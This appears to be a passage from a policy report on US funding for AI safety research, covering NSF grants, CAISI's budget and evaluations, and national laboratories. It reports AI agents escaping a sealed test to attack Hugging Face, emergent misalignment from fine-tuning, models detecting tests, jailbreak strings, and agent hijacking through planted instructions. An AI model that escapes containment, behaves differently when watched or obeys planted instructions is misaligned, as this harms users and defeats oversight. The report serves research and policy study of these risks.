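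Private donors also spend more than the federal floor. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research. Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt and his wife founded, announced a $10 million programme the same year. These amounts cover whole grants, some of which run for more than a year, but the $40 million alone is more than twice the federal floor.

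AI companies probably spend even more, but outsiders can't check because the leading developers don't publish annual safety budgets. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent systems. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share.

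Companies' total research spending is slightly easier to find. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. If 1% of that went to safety, that would be $67 million in six months, about four times the federal floor for a full year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed $49 billion for 2024, but that covers everything from search to self-driving cars. Neither figure shows how much went to safety, and a company could reasonably count work on making a chatbot more polite as safety research.

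### The case for public money

One argument for federal funding, even if companies and donors already spend more, is that companies have little reason to produce or publish some of the most useful results. A developer gains nothing by showing that a rival's safeguards work better than its own, or by building a test that would let a regulator block its next model. More generally, *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that private capital cannot replace public investment in science. Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, said in Federal News Network's *White House science chief calls for boosting ‘modest’ federal AI R&D spending* that only the public will support long-term AI research.

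Both were defending federal research in general, and their argument applies only partly to AI safety. The developers publish safety research, some of it very good, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and released the results. But a company chooses what to publish and when, as OpenAI did with the early warnings of the attack on Hugging Face.

Public money could also pay for people who don't depend on the industry. Donors can't fully ensure that independence, since Open Philanthropy's main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. The government isn't neutral either. Gates and Szakal's plans for a larger CAISI include promoting the worldwide adoption of American AI and the country's "technological and marketplace dominance". An official with that goal might not welcome proof that a leading American model was unsafe. That is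 a good reason to send some of the money to universities through NSF, where outside scientists review proposals, instead of spending it all at the Commerce Department.

The argument about training is probably the strongest. Every oversight design needs people who can test frontier models, whether they work for a commission, CAISI or a private auditor. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July that the government struggles to hire such people. Supporting a doctoral student costs about $100,000 a year, so $10 million would support around 100 students for a year.

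Many of those students would then join AI companies. The public would still benefit from the funding, because a company's own safety team is the first to see a problem. Congress could also ask students to work in government for a period in return for a fellowship. That would suit Kratsios, who wants talented people to come to CAISI for "tours of duty".

### The case against

The most serious objection is that the companies hold the models and the computing power, and a professor with a $500,000 grant cannot train a comparable model. A white paper by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP 2024), a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, noted that developing advanced AI takes so many resources that firms such as OpenAI and Google dominate the field.

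Academic researchers can do a lot with models that anyone can download. In 2023 a team led from Carnegie Mellon University used such models to find strings of text that disabled their safeguards, and the same strings often worked on ChatGPT and other commercial systems. The National Science Foundation also runs a pilot programme that gives academics computing time. But no grant would have let outsiders examine the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, because only OpenAI had it. A legal right of access would help research on unreleased systems more than a larger budget would.

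Critics also say that grants are too slow. NSF commonly takes about six months to decide on a proposal, and a professor may then need months to recruit students, so a project to measure one model's flaws could be out of date before it began. This is a good argument against paying universities to test individual products, which CAISI or an auditor could do faster. It applies much less to research on methods, since a reliable way to tell whether a model is behaving differently because it has detected a test would remain useful after that model was no longer in use.

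NSF can also award funding quickly. After lightning started a fire at the Grand Canyon in 2025, NSF used a rapid award to help scientists monitor the park's only source of water. It could make a similar award after an AI incident, provided the company involved handed over its records.

The last objection is that safety research can make AI more capable, and so speed up the development it is meant to make safer. For example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour, partly to make the systems do what people wanted. OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off a commercial race. Evaluation has a similar effect, because developers train their models to do better on whatever the tests measure. NITRD lists this as a benefit, describing new benchmarks as a way "to spur AI development".

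Companies would probably pay for profitable techniques anyway, so federal grants for them would add little danger or safety. Public money would do more good in areas with no obvious product, such as detecting deliberate sabotage by a model, investigating accidents, or measuring how often a safety test gives the wrong result. An agency can't always tell in advance which projects companies won't fund, but it could ask applicants why a company would not pay for their work.

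## Universities and the National Science Foundation

NSF provides about a quarter of federal support for research at American universities, according to UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion for research*, and its share is higher in computer science. Many doctoral students who study how AI systems fail depend on NSF funding. Congress has protected NSF from the deepest cuts the president proposed, but in 2026 much of the money did not reach researchers.

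### From an appropriation to a doctoral student

Congress funds NSF through a few large accounts. The main research account received $7.2 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). NSF divides this money among directorates, each covering a group of related fields. The computer science directorate, which had $989.4 million in 2024, splits its share among programmes, and each programme publishes a call for proposals that sets a maximum award and often a deadline.

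Suppose a professor wants to study whether AI models behave differently when they detect a test. She sends NSF a 15-page proposal in October 2026. A programme officer, who is a scientist on NSF's staff or on loan from a university, asks outside researchers to judge its scientific merit and likely benefit to society. In a normal year about one proposal in four succeeds. She might hear back in April 2027 and receive the money in July. Doctoral students usually apply in December and start the following September, so a student she recruited after hearing from NSF would not start until September 2028, almost two years after she sent the proposal. She could save a year or more by hiring a student already at her university.

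In recent years the directorate's standard small grant has been worth up to $600,000 over three years, or $200,000 a year. Supporting one student, including tuition and the university's overheads, takes about half of that. The other half might pay for a month or two of the professor's salary, some travel and computing, and part of a second student. A doctorate takes five or six years, so the grant runs out about halfway through.

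NSF also supports some students directly. Its graduate fellowships pay $37,000 a year for living costs for three years and let the student choose the subject, so a fellow can work on AI safety even when NSF is not inviting proposals on it.

### What NSF's safety money has paid for

The NSF programme most directly concerned with AI safety is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which began in early 2023. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with it, provided part of the money. NSF asked for proposals on how to establish with high confidence that a system which learns from data will stay safe, including in situations its designers did not foresee. NSF announced the first grants that October, five months after the deadline, totalling $10.9 million for about a dozen projects.

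Many of those projects concern robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. An engineer can state mathematically what a drone must not do, such as enter a certain area, and then try to prove that it never will. Nobody has an equally precise definition of a harmful conversation, so these results will help regulators of frontier models only indirectly.

A project at the University of Wisconsin–Madison did deal with language models. Xuefeng Du, Chaowei Xiao and Sharon Li, who also had other funders, published a method in 2024 for detecting when a model makes things up. Earlier detectors usually needed people to mark thousands of answers as true or false. The new method uses unmarked answers. It finds patterns in the model's internal activity that tend to separate invented answers from the rest, uses them to guess which answers are false, and trains a detector on those guesses. In a test on a standard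 set of questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions, the detector could tell a false answer from a true one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The result is useful, but the main experiments used small models that anyone can download. Deliberate deception would worry a regulator more than an honest mistake, and the two may look quite different inside a model. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies such as OpenAI do not give to outsiders.

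The programme had a second deadline in January 2024, and no third call appears to have followed. Its grants last up to three years, so the first ones were due to finish around the end of 2026 and the rest should finish in 2027. A student who joined one of these projects at the start may have to complete a doctorate with other funding.

NSF has put larger sums into the National AI Research Institutes, which typically receive $20 million over five years. The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society, which NSF and NIST have funded since 2023, has the title closest to AI safety. The University of Maryland leads the institute, which includes three other universities. Its members study how people come to trust AI systems and how the public could take part in designing them. Hal Daumé, its founding director, co-wrote a study in which 80 people checked factual claims using either a language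 model or a search engine. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those using the language model were faster, but they tended to believe it even when its explanation was wrong. An auditor who relied on one AI system to check another could make the same mistake.

Two other institutes have related aims. The University of California, Santa Barbara leads one that develops AI agents to defend computer networks, which is mainly security research that uses AI. The other, at Brown University, began in 2025 and works on trustworthy AI assistants, especially for mental health. None of the three institutes focuses mainly on models that escape human control. Each also has less money than its announcement suggests, because several universities share its $4 million a year.

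### Lending computers to researchers

The National AI Research Resource is meant to provide the computing that grants rarely cover. NSF opened a pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and several companies. Researchers submit a short proposal, and successful applicants get time on a publicly funded supercomputer or credits with a commercial provider. NSF devoted the first call to safe and trustworthy AI, including better ways to test models and to understand how they work. By the middle of 2025, the pilot had supported more than 400 projects on many subjects.

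Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits, and OpenAI up to $1 million in credits for research on subjects that included AI safety. OpenAI's credits let researchers query its released models, but not examine their internals or test unreleased models. The companies could also withdraw the donations that researchers rely on to study them.

The task force that planned the full resource estimated in 2023 that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Congress has provided far less. In 2025 NSF invited bids to run a permanent operations centre, offering up to $35 million. That would pay for staff to coordinate the computers but would not buy many computers. Obernolte sponsors the House version of the bill to put the resource into law. Like every other pending bill, it lapses on January 3.

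### What Congress voted for NSF

Congress appropriated $9.06 billion for NSF in fiscal year 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president cancelled $234 million meant for large research equipment after declaring that it did not meet an emergency need. That left about $8.83 billion, and he requested less than half that amount for each of the next two years.

| Fiscal year | Request | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted |
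|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $3.90 billion | $7.0 billion | $9.0 billion | $8.75 billion |
| 2027 | $3.96 billion | $7.0 billion | About $8.83 billion | Nothing yet |

Some sources give NSF's request for 2027 as $4.86 billion, which includes $900 million to build an icebreaking ship for the Antarctic.

The House passed the 2026 bill by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, with White House support, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The president had asked to cut NSF by more than half but accepted a cut of about 1% from what was left of the 2025 budget.

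The president's budget requests for 2026 and 2027 would both have protected NSF's spending on AI while shrinking its computer science directorate, which funds the training of AI researchers. For 2026 he asked for $655.2 million for AI, 3% more than in 2024, but only $346.3 million for the directorate, a cut of 65%. NSF counts AI spending across all its directorates, so at least $308.9 million of the AI money would have had to come from outside computer science. Students of AI safety might have found more AI programmes to apply to but fewer professors with the money to supervise them. The paragraph on AI in the overview of the 2027 request mentions scientific discovery, innovation and economic growth, but not safety. The overview also promises places to test AI systems in realistic conditions, although NSF presents these mainly as a way to bring products to market.

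The House Appropriations Committee approved $7 billion for the NSF for 2027 in May, by 32 votes to 28, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The University of Washington's *Report for House Commerce-Justice-Science Approps Bill Now Available* puts the cut to the main research account at $736 million. The real cut would be larger because the House would also fund education programmes from that account, and those programmes received a separate $938 million in 2026. Together, the two accounts would fall by about $1.7 billion, or a fifth.

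Senate appropriators released a draft in November with a modest increase, according to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026). By November 30, none of the 12 spending bills for 2027 had become law, and the House had passed only three, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The stopgap that Trump signed in September expires on December 11. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* says another stopgap appears inevitable. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, would like it to last until February, and the White House has suggested March 31. Either date would leave NSF's budget to the new Democratic majorities, who are likely to prefer the Senate's figure.

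### The money NSF held back

In 2026 the appropriation was a poor guide to what universities received. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reported in January that Senate Democrats had said it would support 10,000 new awards. By June 15 NSF had made only an eighth as many new grants as it had by the same date in fiscal year 2025, according to *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*. NSF made none between June 4 and June 12, which Grant Witness (2026), a group that tracks federal grants, considers unprecedented in modern times. Zhang (2026), in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*, reports that by early September NSF had issued over 40% fewer research grants than in recent years.

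In October, The New York Times reported that NSF had withheld $1.4 billion, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to the extract in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). This explains much of the shortfall. An NSF spokesman told the newspaper that the agency had moved the money to invest in agency priorities that matched the administration's. According to UA.News, two unnamed sources said these priorities included AI and quantum computing.

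Earlier reports may describe some of the same money. Nature's *NSF set to issue lowest number of new grants in four decades* (2026) reported in August that NSF was holding back $1 billion for a special White House project. According to Eos, people familiar with the cuts suspected that the cuts would fund X-Labs, a new $1.5 billion NSF programme for independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. NSF cut the biology directorate by $200 million, although Congress had limited cuts to individual directorates. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, senators complain in their draft for 2027 that the administration ignored those limits.

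AI researchers could gain if the $1.4 billion does go to AI. But a programme for teams that build new technology is not an obvious source of funding for a professor who wants to show how the technology fails. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, has asked NSF whether it intends to spend the money and whether the White House gave it instructions. Her party will be able to demand the records once it controls the House. NSF's research appropriation normally stays available for two years, so the agency can probably still spend the money on ordinary grants until September 30, 2027.

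The White House budget office has also proposed a rule that would let political appointees choose which proposals to fund, instead of leaving the choice largely to scientific reviewers. Kovac reports that Kratsios defended the rule in July as a remedy for a decline in unconventional ideas, and that thousands of scientists objected. The House's September stopgap paused the rule, according to Kovac's *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*, but the Senate's full-year bills neither repeal nor explicitly pause it. Outside review is one of the main reasons to fund AI safety research through NSF rather than the Commerce Department. Letting an appointee reject a study of a leading company's model would remove much of that advantage.

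### Cancelled grants and lost staff

NSF began laying off a tenth of its staff in February 2025 and ended more than 1,000 awards in April, Mother Jones (2025) reported. By late May it had cancelled over 1,600 grants worth about $1.5 billion, mostly in science education and diversity, according to The Daily Climate's *NSF grant funding falls by half as Trump administration slashes science budgets*. New research funding was then 51% below its ten-year average.

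Total spending recovered by the end of that fiscal year. NSF committed about $8.17 billion, roughly the same as in 2024, according to a Science magazine analysis summarised in Briefly's *Science*. But the number of new research grants fell from 11,000 to 8,800, partly because NSF paid for more grants in full at the start instead of a year at a time. This makes existing grants safer from future cuts but leaves less money for new applicants in the year of the change, and a young field such as AI safety has many new applicants.

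The effect on computer science is hard to measure, because the most detailed accounts of the 2026 shortfall concern physics, astronomy and biology. Some of the awards NSF cancelled in April 2025 dealt with misinformation, and computer scientists do much of the work on detecting false or AI-generated material, so some of the funding they lost was for work close to AI safety, though this was probably a small part of the $1.5 billion. Garisto (2026), in *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities*, reports that NSF also slowed its awards to certain universities without making the reason clear.

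NSF could take longer to recover from losing staff than from losing grants. Programme officers write the calls for proposals, choose the reviewers and recommend which projects to fund. If the few officers who understand AI evaluation leave, NSF would take a year or more to run a good competition in the subject, even if Congress restored the whole budget.

### The $5 billion for AI in science

On July 22 the administration announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, its programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Kovac reports that the money comes from the budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies. Most of it is therefore probably existing funding put to a new use. More than 15 agencies are taking part. Their contributions include datasets and the use of laboratories as well as research grants, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion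 for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* lists some of the projects. The Department of Veterans Affairs will use health and genetic records to train models that identify disease earlier. The Energy Department will use AI to plan the electricity grid and work with the Pentagon to design and test parts for conventional and nuclear weapons faster. NSF plans to support automated laboratories and very large datasets for training future AI systems.

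None of these projects is AI safety research. A team can find a new drug without learning why its model sometimes gives false answers. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Commits Over $5B To Genesis Mission* also mentions better detection of biological and nuclear threats, which could make the country safer without making AI systems more reliable.

One scientist's experience shows how the programme can redirect research. Farren Isaacs, a biologist at Yale, learned in January that a federal grant he was trying to renew would end. Isaacs said he then won money from the Genesis Mission because his laboratory was already developing AI to design genomes (Riddle, 2026, *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*). A computer scientist who studies deception by AI models would find it much harder to present that work as a way to speed up biology or chemistry.

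Some safety research could still come out of the programme. An automated laboratory that acts on a model's mistakes could waste months of work or mix the wrong chemicals, so its operators will have to check the model. If the agencies spent 1% of the $5 billion on such checks and published the methods, the $50 million would be about three times the lowest estimate of what the government spent on AI safety research in 2025. But part of the $5 billion is data and equipment rather than cash, and the checks would mostly concern scientific errors.

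### The House Science Committee's bills

In July, the House Science Committee approved 11 bills that contain most of the Great American AI Act, apart from its rules for developers. The original package covered federal AI research, cybersecurity, school curricula, teacher training and workforce programmes, according to Saxena. Its most important funding for safety was $100 million a year for CAISI, but that money was not in place when the first year it was meant to cover began in October.

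That sum was an authorization, and Congress can appropriate much less than it authorizes. In 2022, it authorized $17.8 billion for NSF in fiscal year 2026, in a law that members of both parties praised as a historic investment in science. It then appropriated $8.75 billion, or 49% of that amount.

An authorization can still change what an agency does with the money it has. If the new Congress takes up the bills again, it could require NSF to hold a competition for AI safety research every year and to spend a minimum amount on it. That would probably help university researchers more than a high authorized amount that appropriators don't fund. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program had no such requirement, so NSF could let it end after two rounds without a vote in Congress.

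### Research without a frontier model

The most capable models cost far more to train than any university grant could cover. Heron, the imaginary model in the licensing example, takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the training would take about 83 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $170 million, and a professor's entire $600,000 grant would cover less than half of 1% of it.

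Studying a finished model is much cheaper. Eight of the same chips can run most models that developers have released for download, and renting them continuously for a month costs about $12,000. Many academics can't afford even that. In 2024 Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions, and 85% of them had no budget for renting computing power. Most had access to between one and eight chips. The sample is small and probably included many people who were unhappy about the problem, but the figures are consistent with the size of a typical grant.

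The same team showed how much computing careful engineering can save. The original developers of one small language model, with a billion parameters, trained it on 64 chips in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues found that they could train it on four chips in 18 days, using less than half as many chip-days. But Heron has 500 billion parameters, and no saving of that kind would put a frontier model within reach.

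Researchers outside the AI companies have still made important discoveries. In early 2025 Jan Betley and other researchers at non-profit groups and universities used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to further train GPT-4o, then one of the company's leading models, on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. About 20% of the altered model's answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code were harmful, and some included the claim that AI should enslave humanity. Few people had expected training on flawed code to affect answers on other subjects.

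But they could not examine GPT-4o's internal activity to find out why it happened. OpenAI's researchers could, and that summer they reported patterns in that activity that strengthened or weakened the behaviour. Academics can do similar work on downloadable models, but the results may not apply to the more capable models that companies don't release for download.

Research on the internal workings of AI models may be falling further behind the largest models. Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found a growing lag when they reviewed published studies for a 2024 paper led from Northeastern University. They had an interest in this conclusion because they were building a remedy, the National Deep Inference Fabric, with $9 million from NSF. This service keeps very large downloadable models running on shared computers. Researchers anywhere can send in experiments that read or change a model's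 internal activity and get back the results without paying to run the whole model. It is a good use of public money because one installation can serve hundreds of teams, but it cannot host a model whose owner will not release it.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that asking a model questions is not enough for a serious audit. Auditors who can see a model's internal activity can find weaknesses more efficiently, and those who can retrain it can check whether its safeguards have removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it. Companies reply that wider access would make it easier to steal a model. They could reduce that risk by hosting researchers' experiments on their own computers, as the Northeastern service does with public models.

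A more modest proposal is for AI companies to promise not to punish researchers who test their models for safety. Companies' terms of use often forbid what a safety test requires, such as trying to get dangerous instructions out of a model, so a researcher can lose an account for doing useful work. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to protect good-faith testers from suspension and lawsuits, and more than 350 people signed a letter in support. This would cost the government nothing, but it would help only with released models.

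Universities could study unreleased models through the auditors in the FRONTIER Act. A licensed auditor has the right to subcontract, so it could hire a university team that specialises in, say, detecting when a model recognises a test. The developer would want to keep the results secret, but doctoral students have to publish to graduate. Congress could settle this conflict in advance by giving researchers the right to publish their methods and general findings after a fixed period, with the details of any dangerous capability removed.

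## Federal laboratories and defence research agencies

Much of the work on AI models' most dangerous abilities falls to laboratories that can keep it secret, because doctoral students have to publish. The federal government has weapons designers, biodefence specialists and computers with no internet connection, but it devotes very little of their time to AI safety.

### What government laboratories can do

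American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, so an AI model's answer to a question about warheads might be classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's warheads, employs people who can check such answers.

The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models in a classified setting in 2024. It then worked with the company on a filter to separate dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones about reactors or medicine. The agency supplied a list of warning signs that it could share, and Anthropic used a model to write several hundred sample questions. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the filter had caught about 95% of the dangerous questions without flagging any of the harmless ones. The result is promising, but the company was assessing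 its own product with artificial questions, and someone trying to build a weapon would probably disguise their questions.

The government's advantage in biology is smaller. Researchers have to watch beginners work in a real laboratory to find out whether a model helps them grow a pathogen. OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of this kind in 2024, using harmless tasks such as growing cells. A university could do the same, and a few universities have laboratories secure enough for the deadliest viruses. But government scientists can draw on intelligence about what terrorists and foreign weapons programmes have tried, which helps them choose what to test.

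Secure computing has mattered more since OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly sealed test and attacked Hugging Face. Los Alamos has run an OpenAI model on Venado, a supercomputer that it moved to a classified network in 2025. Such a network is physically separate from the internet, so agents taking a hacking test there would not have the escape route that OpenAI's agents used. But the developer would have to be willing to hand over the model.

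Government laboratories can also keep measuring the same thing for decades. NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000, using photographs that developers never see. In 2018 it tested 127 programs on a database of 26.6 million photographs. The best failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. A 2019 study used 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people to test 189 programs from 99 developers. Many of the programs were 10 to 100 times as likely to confuse two Black or Asian people as two white people.

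These results are strong evidence because the samples were huge and the developers could not tune their software to the photographs. A three-year university grant could not have paid for the series. Nobody has comparable results for deception or loss of control in language models, partly because researchers do not yet agree on how to measure either.

### CAISI's money and staff

CAISI's appropriation has not grown since 2024, although AI models have become far more capable. The staff figures below come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. They start in 2025 and cover everyone who works on AI at NIST, including CAISI's staff.

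| Fiscal year | CAISI | All NIST work on AI | Full-time staff on all NIST AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | – | – |
| 2025 | $10 million | $51 million | 67 |
| 2026 | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | $56 million | 82 |
| 2027 (request) | $27 million | $73 million | 111 |

The explanatory statement that accompanied the appropriations act, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million is for CAISI. It does not support accounts that give the centre much more, such as Cummings's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, which describes $55 million as CAISI's operating budget for 2026.

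The act itself gives NIST's laboratories a single large sum. According to the Congressional Record (2026), section 4 gives the explanatory statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a House–Senate conference report. Agencies normally follow such reports, though courts do not usually treat them as binding law.

The other $45 million or so pays for NIST's wider work on AI, most of it outside CAISI. In a presentation, NIST (2026) divides the work of its Information Technology Laboratory into research and testing, guidelines and standards, AI for organisations, and contact with outside groups. Some of this is safety research under a broad definition. NIST's recent AI projects also include two centres run by MITRE, a non-profit research contractor. One is meant to make American factories more productive, and NIST says the agreement aims to remove barriers to innovation, goals that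 have little to do with whether a model is safe.

The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for agencies to replace old computer systems. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI is receiving $10 million from it over two years. Since 2024 the fund has generally required agencies to repay at least half of any new investment, and in 2025 it began prioritizing full repayment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. CAISI may therefore have to use part of a later budget to pay for this year's work.

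The loan also explains why comparisons with Britain differ. Transformer includes it and calculates that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press, which leaves it out, puts the British institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's.

Staff shortages and delays in spending have also constrained NIST's AI work. In 2025 NIST committed only $38.2 million of the $51 million it received for AI, and carried most of the rest into the following year. It had 81 AI posts but only enough staff to fill 67 full time. Gates and Szakal showed in June 2026 that the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's plan for spending its 2026 money, more than eight months into the fiscal year. A larger appropriation would help less if the administration took most of the year to release it.

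### The 2027 request and the bills in Congress

The president's request for 2027 would raise CAISI's budget from a base of $11 million to $27 million, according to NIST's submission. Gates and Szakal's figure of $28 million seems to include an inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work. Of the $16 million increase, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, including work to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".

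The rest of NIST would shrink. Its total budget would fall from $1.85 billion to $854 million, though $663 million of that drop comes from ending one-off projects that members of Congress had added. The request would also cut biotechnology by about a third and basic measurement science by a fifth. CAISI would have more people to run biological tests, but fewer colleagues at NIST who could judge whether a model's advice on growing cells was sound.

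The House Appropriations Committee's bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the president requested and 14% less than they received in 2026. Any increase for CAISI would then have to come from other research. Neither that bill nor the Senate's version has become law.

The Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, almost four times the request. The sponsors reduced the amount to $20 million when they split up the draft. The House Science Committee approved this version, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on June 25 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that limits how much a new bill can authorize. FedScoop reports that Obernolte, the sponsor, offered an amendment to restore the $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could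 yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

In April the software company Workday and an industry association joined ARI (2026) and other groups in asking House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI, without naming an amount.

### How many evaluations the money would buy

CAISI does not publish the cost of an evaluation, but NIST's planned salaries allow a rough estimate. Most of the new research posts would pay $143,913 or $169,279 a year, and benefits would add more than a third. With equipment and office costs, each person might cost $300,000 a year. Suppose an evaluation occupies ten people for two months, half of it on testing and half on preparation and writing up:

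10 people × 2 months × $25,000 a month = $500,000

Computing and outside specialists might cost as much again, bringing the total to $1 million. The table below shows how many evaluations CAISI could afford if it spent half its budget on them and the rest on developing methods, writing guidance and keeping its systems secure. The last column shows how many it could afford if each evaluation cost twice as much.

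| Annual budget | Evaluations at $1 million each | Evaluations at $2 million each |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (2026 appropriation) | 5 | 2 |
| $20 million (AI Security and Innovation Act) | 10 | 5 |
| $27 million (2027 request) | 13 | 6 |
| $100 million (Great American AI Act) | 50 | 25 |

If six companies each released four frontier models a year, CAISI would need to run 24 evaluations a year. Only the $100 million budget would cover them, and it would do so even at the higher cost. It would not also cover a full evaluation of every monthly update, though CAISI could use shorter tests for those.

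In its own, more cautious forecast, NIST expects CAISI to publish four reports in 2027 without the increase and eight with it, rising to 12 a year from 2029. Eight reports from a $27 million budget is about $3.4 million each, and at that rate $100 million would pay for about 30. The $3.4 million figure probably overstates the cost of an evaluation, because the budget also pays for tests that CAISI never publishes.

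Hiring could be harder than securing funding. On the same assumptions, 50 evaluations a year would require 83 full-time evaluators, about as many people as NIST employs on all its AI work. The request would add 34 posts, including three for administrative support, and NIST expects hiring delays to leave the equivalent of nine of them empty in the first year.

### What CAISI's published tests found

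In January 2025 the centre's staff published a study of agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. They tested an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office tasks in a simulated workplace. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while new attacks that the staff developed with their British counterparts succeeded 81% of the time.

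They also tried each attack 25 times, because an attacker can send another email, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The study covered one model in a simulated office, so its percentages are weak evidence about other agents. But it is good evidence that a model can look safe because the test uses old attacks. A regulator that wrote a fixed test into its rules would soon have this problem.

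CAISI's largest published comparison, released that September, tested three of DeepSeek's models and four American ones on 19 sets of tasks. DeepSeek's agents were more likely to obey planted instructions. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The best American model also solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks.

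The choice of questions cannot explain a gap as wide as 94% to 8%. Some of the gap may come from filters, which a company can add when it runs a model on its own computers but which a downloaded copy lacks. The study also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese government's claims, and it compared their prices. Those are reasonable subjects for a commerce department, but they make the study partly an argument for buying American models. CAISI has not published anything as critical about a leading American model, although it has tested several before release.

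CAISI has published no such reports since the summer. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. In August, members of Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre still publishes some material, and NIST has since released its guidance on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI systems. The guidance is useful after the attack on Hugging Face, but it does not describe how any particular model behaved. If the ban on model reports continues, CAISI will also miss the target of eight published reports that NIST used to justify the larger budget.

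### The Energy Department

The Energy Department could pay for a much larger effort. The Senate's draft energy and water bill would give it $54.2 billion for 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*, and it already spends more than ten times as much on AI research as NIST. Some legislators have considered moving CAISI there, Transformer reports, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting business could conflict with testing companies' products. The Energy Department has the computers and security clearances needed for the work. But it also runs the Genesis Mission, the administration's AI-for-science programme, which would give it its own reasons to want new models quickly.

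The Department of Energy's work on AI safety is scattered. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) tests AI systems for nuclear risks, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory has had a centre for AI security research since 2023, which studies how attackers could deceive or corrupt AI systems. The ATOMIC Act would give the NNSA's testing a basis in law, so that it depended less on arrangements with individual developers.

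The department also runs evaluation testbeds, which are shared facilities for trying out AI systems. Argonne National Laboratory's AI Testbed lets scientists try new kinds of AI chip and compare how fast they run. This helps a laboratory decide which computer to buy but doesn't test whether a model is safe. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a different kind of testbed, where researchers could try out AI systems in secure, realistic settings. FedScoop reported that the Great American AI Act would have required the Energy Department, NIST and NSF to set up a testbed programme for evaluating AI systems. A testbed of this kind could give universities a safe place to study AI agents that break into computers.

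Safety is a small part of the Genesis Mission. The order that created it includes security rules, but these mainly cover who may use the government's data and how to keep it from foreign powers. The order sets no minimum for research on whether the models are reliable. Requiring even a small share of the budget to go to this research would be easy to defend to people who have no interest in AI catastrophes, because it would also improve the science.

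### DARPA and the intelligence agencies

Defence research agencies have studied faults in AI systems since before CAISI existed. Armies care about these faults because an enemy will try to fool their machines. A few stickers on a road sign can make an image recognition system misread it, and a similar method might hide a tank from such a system.

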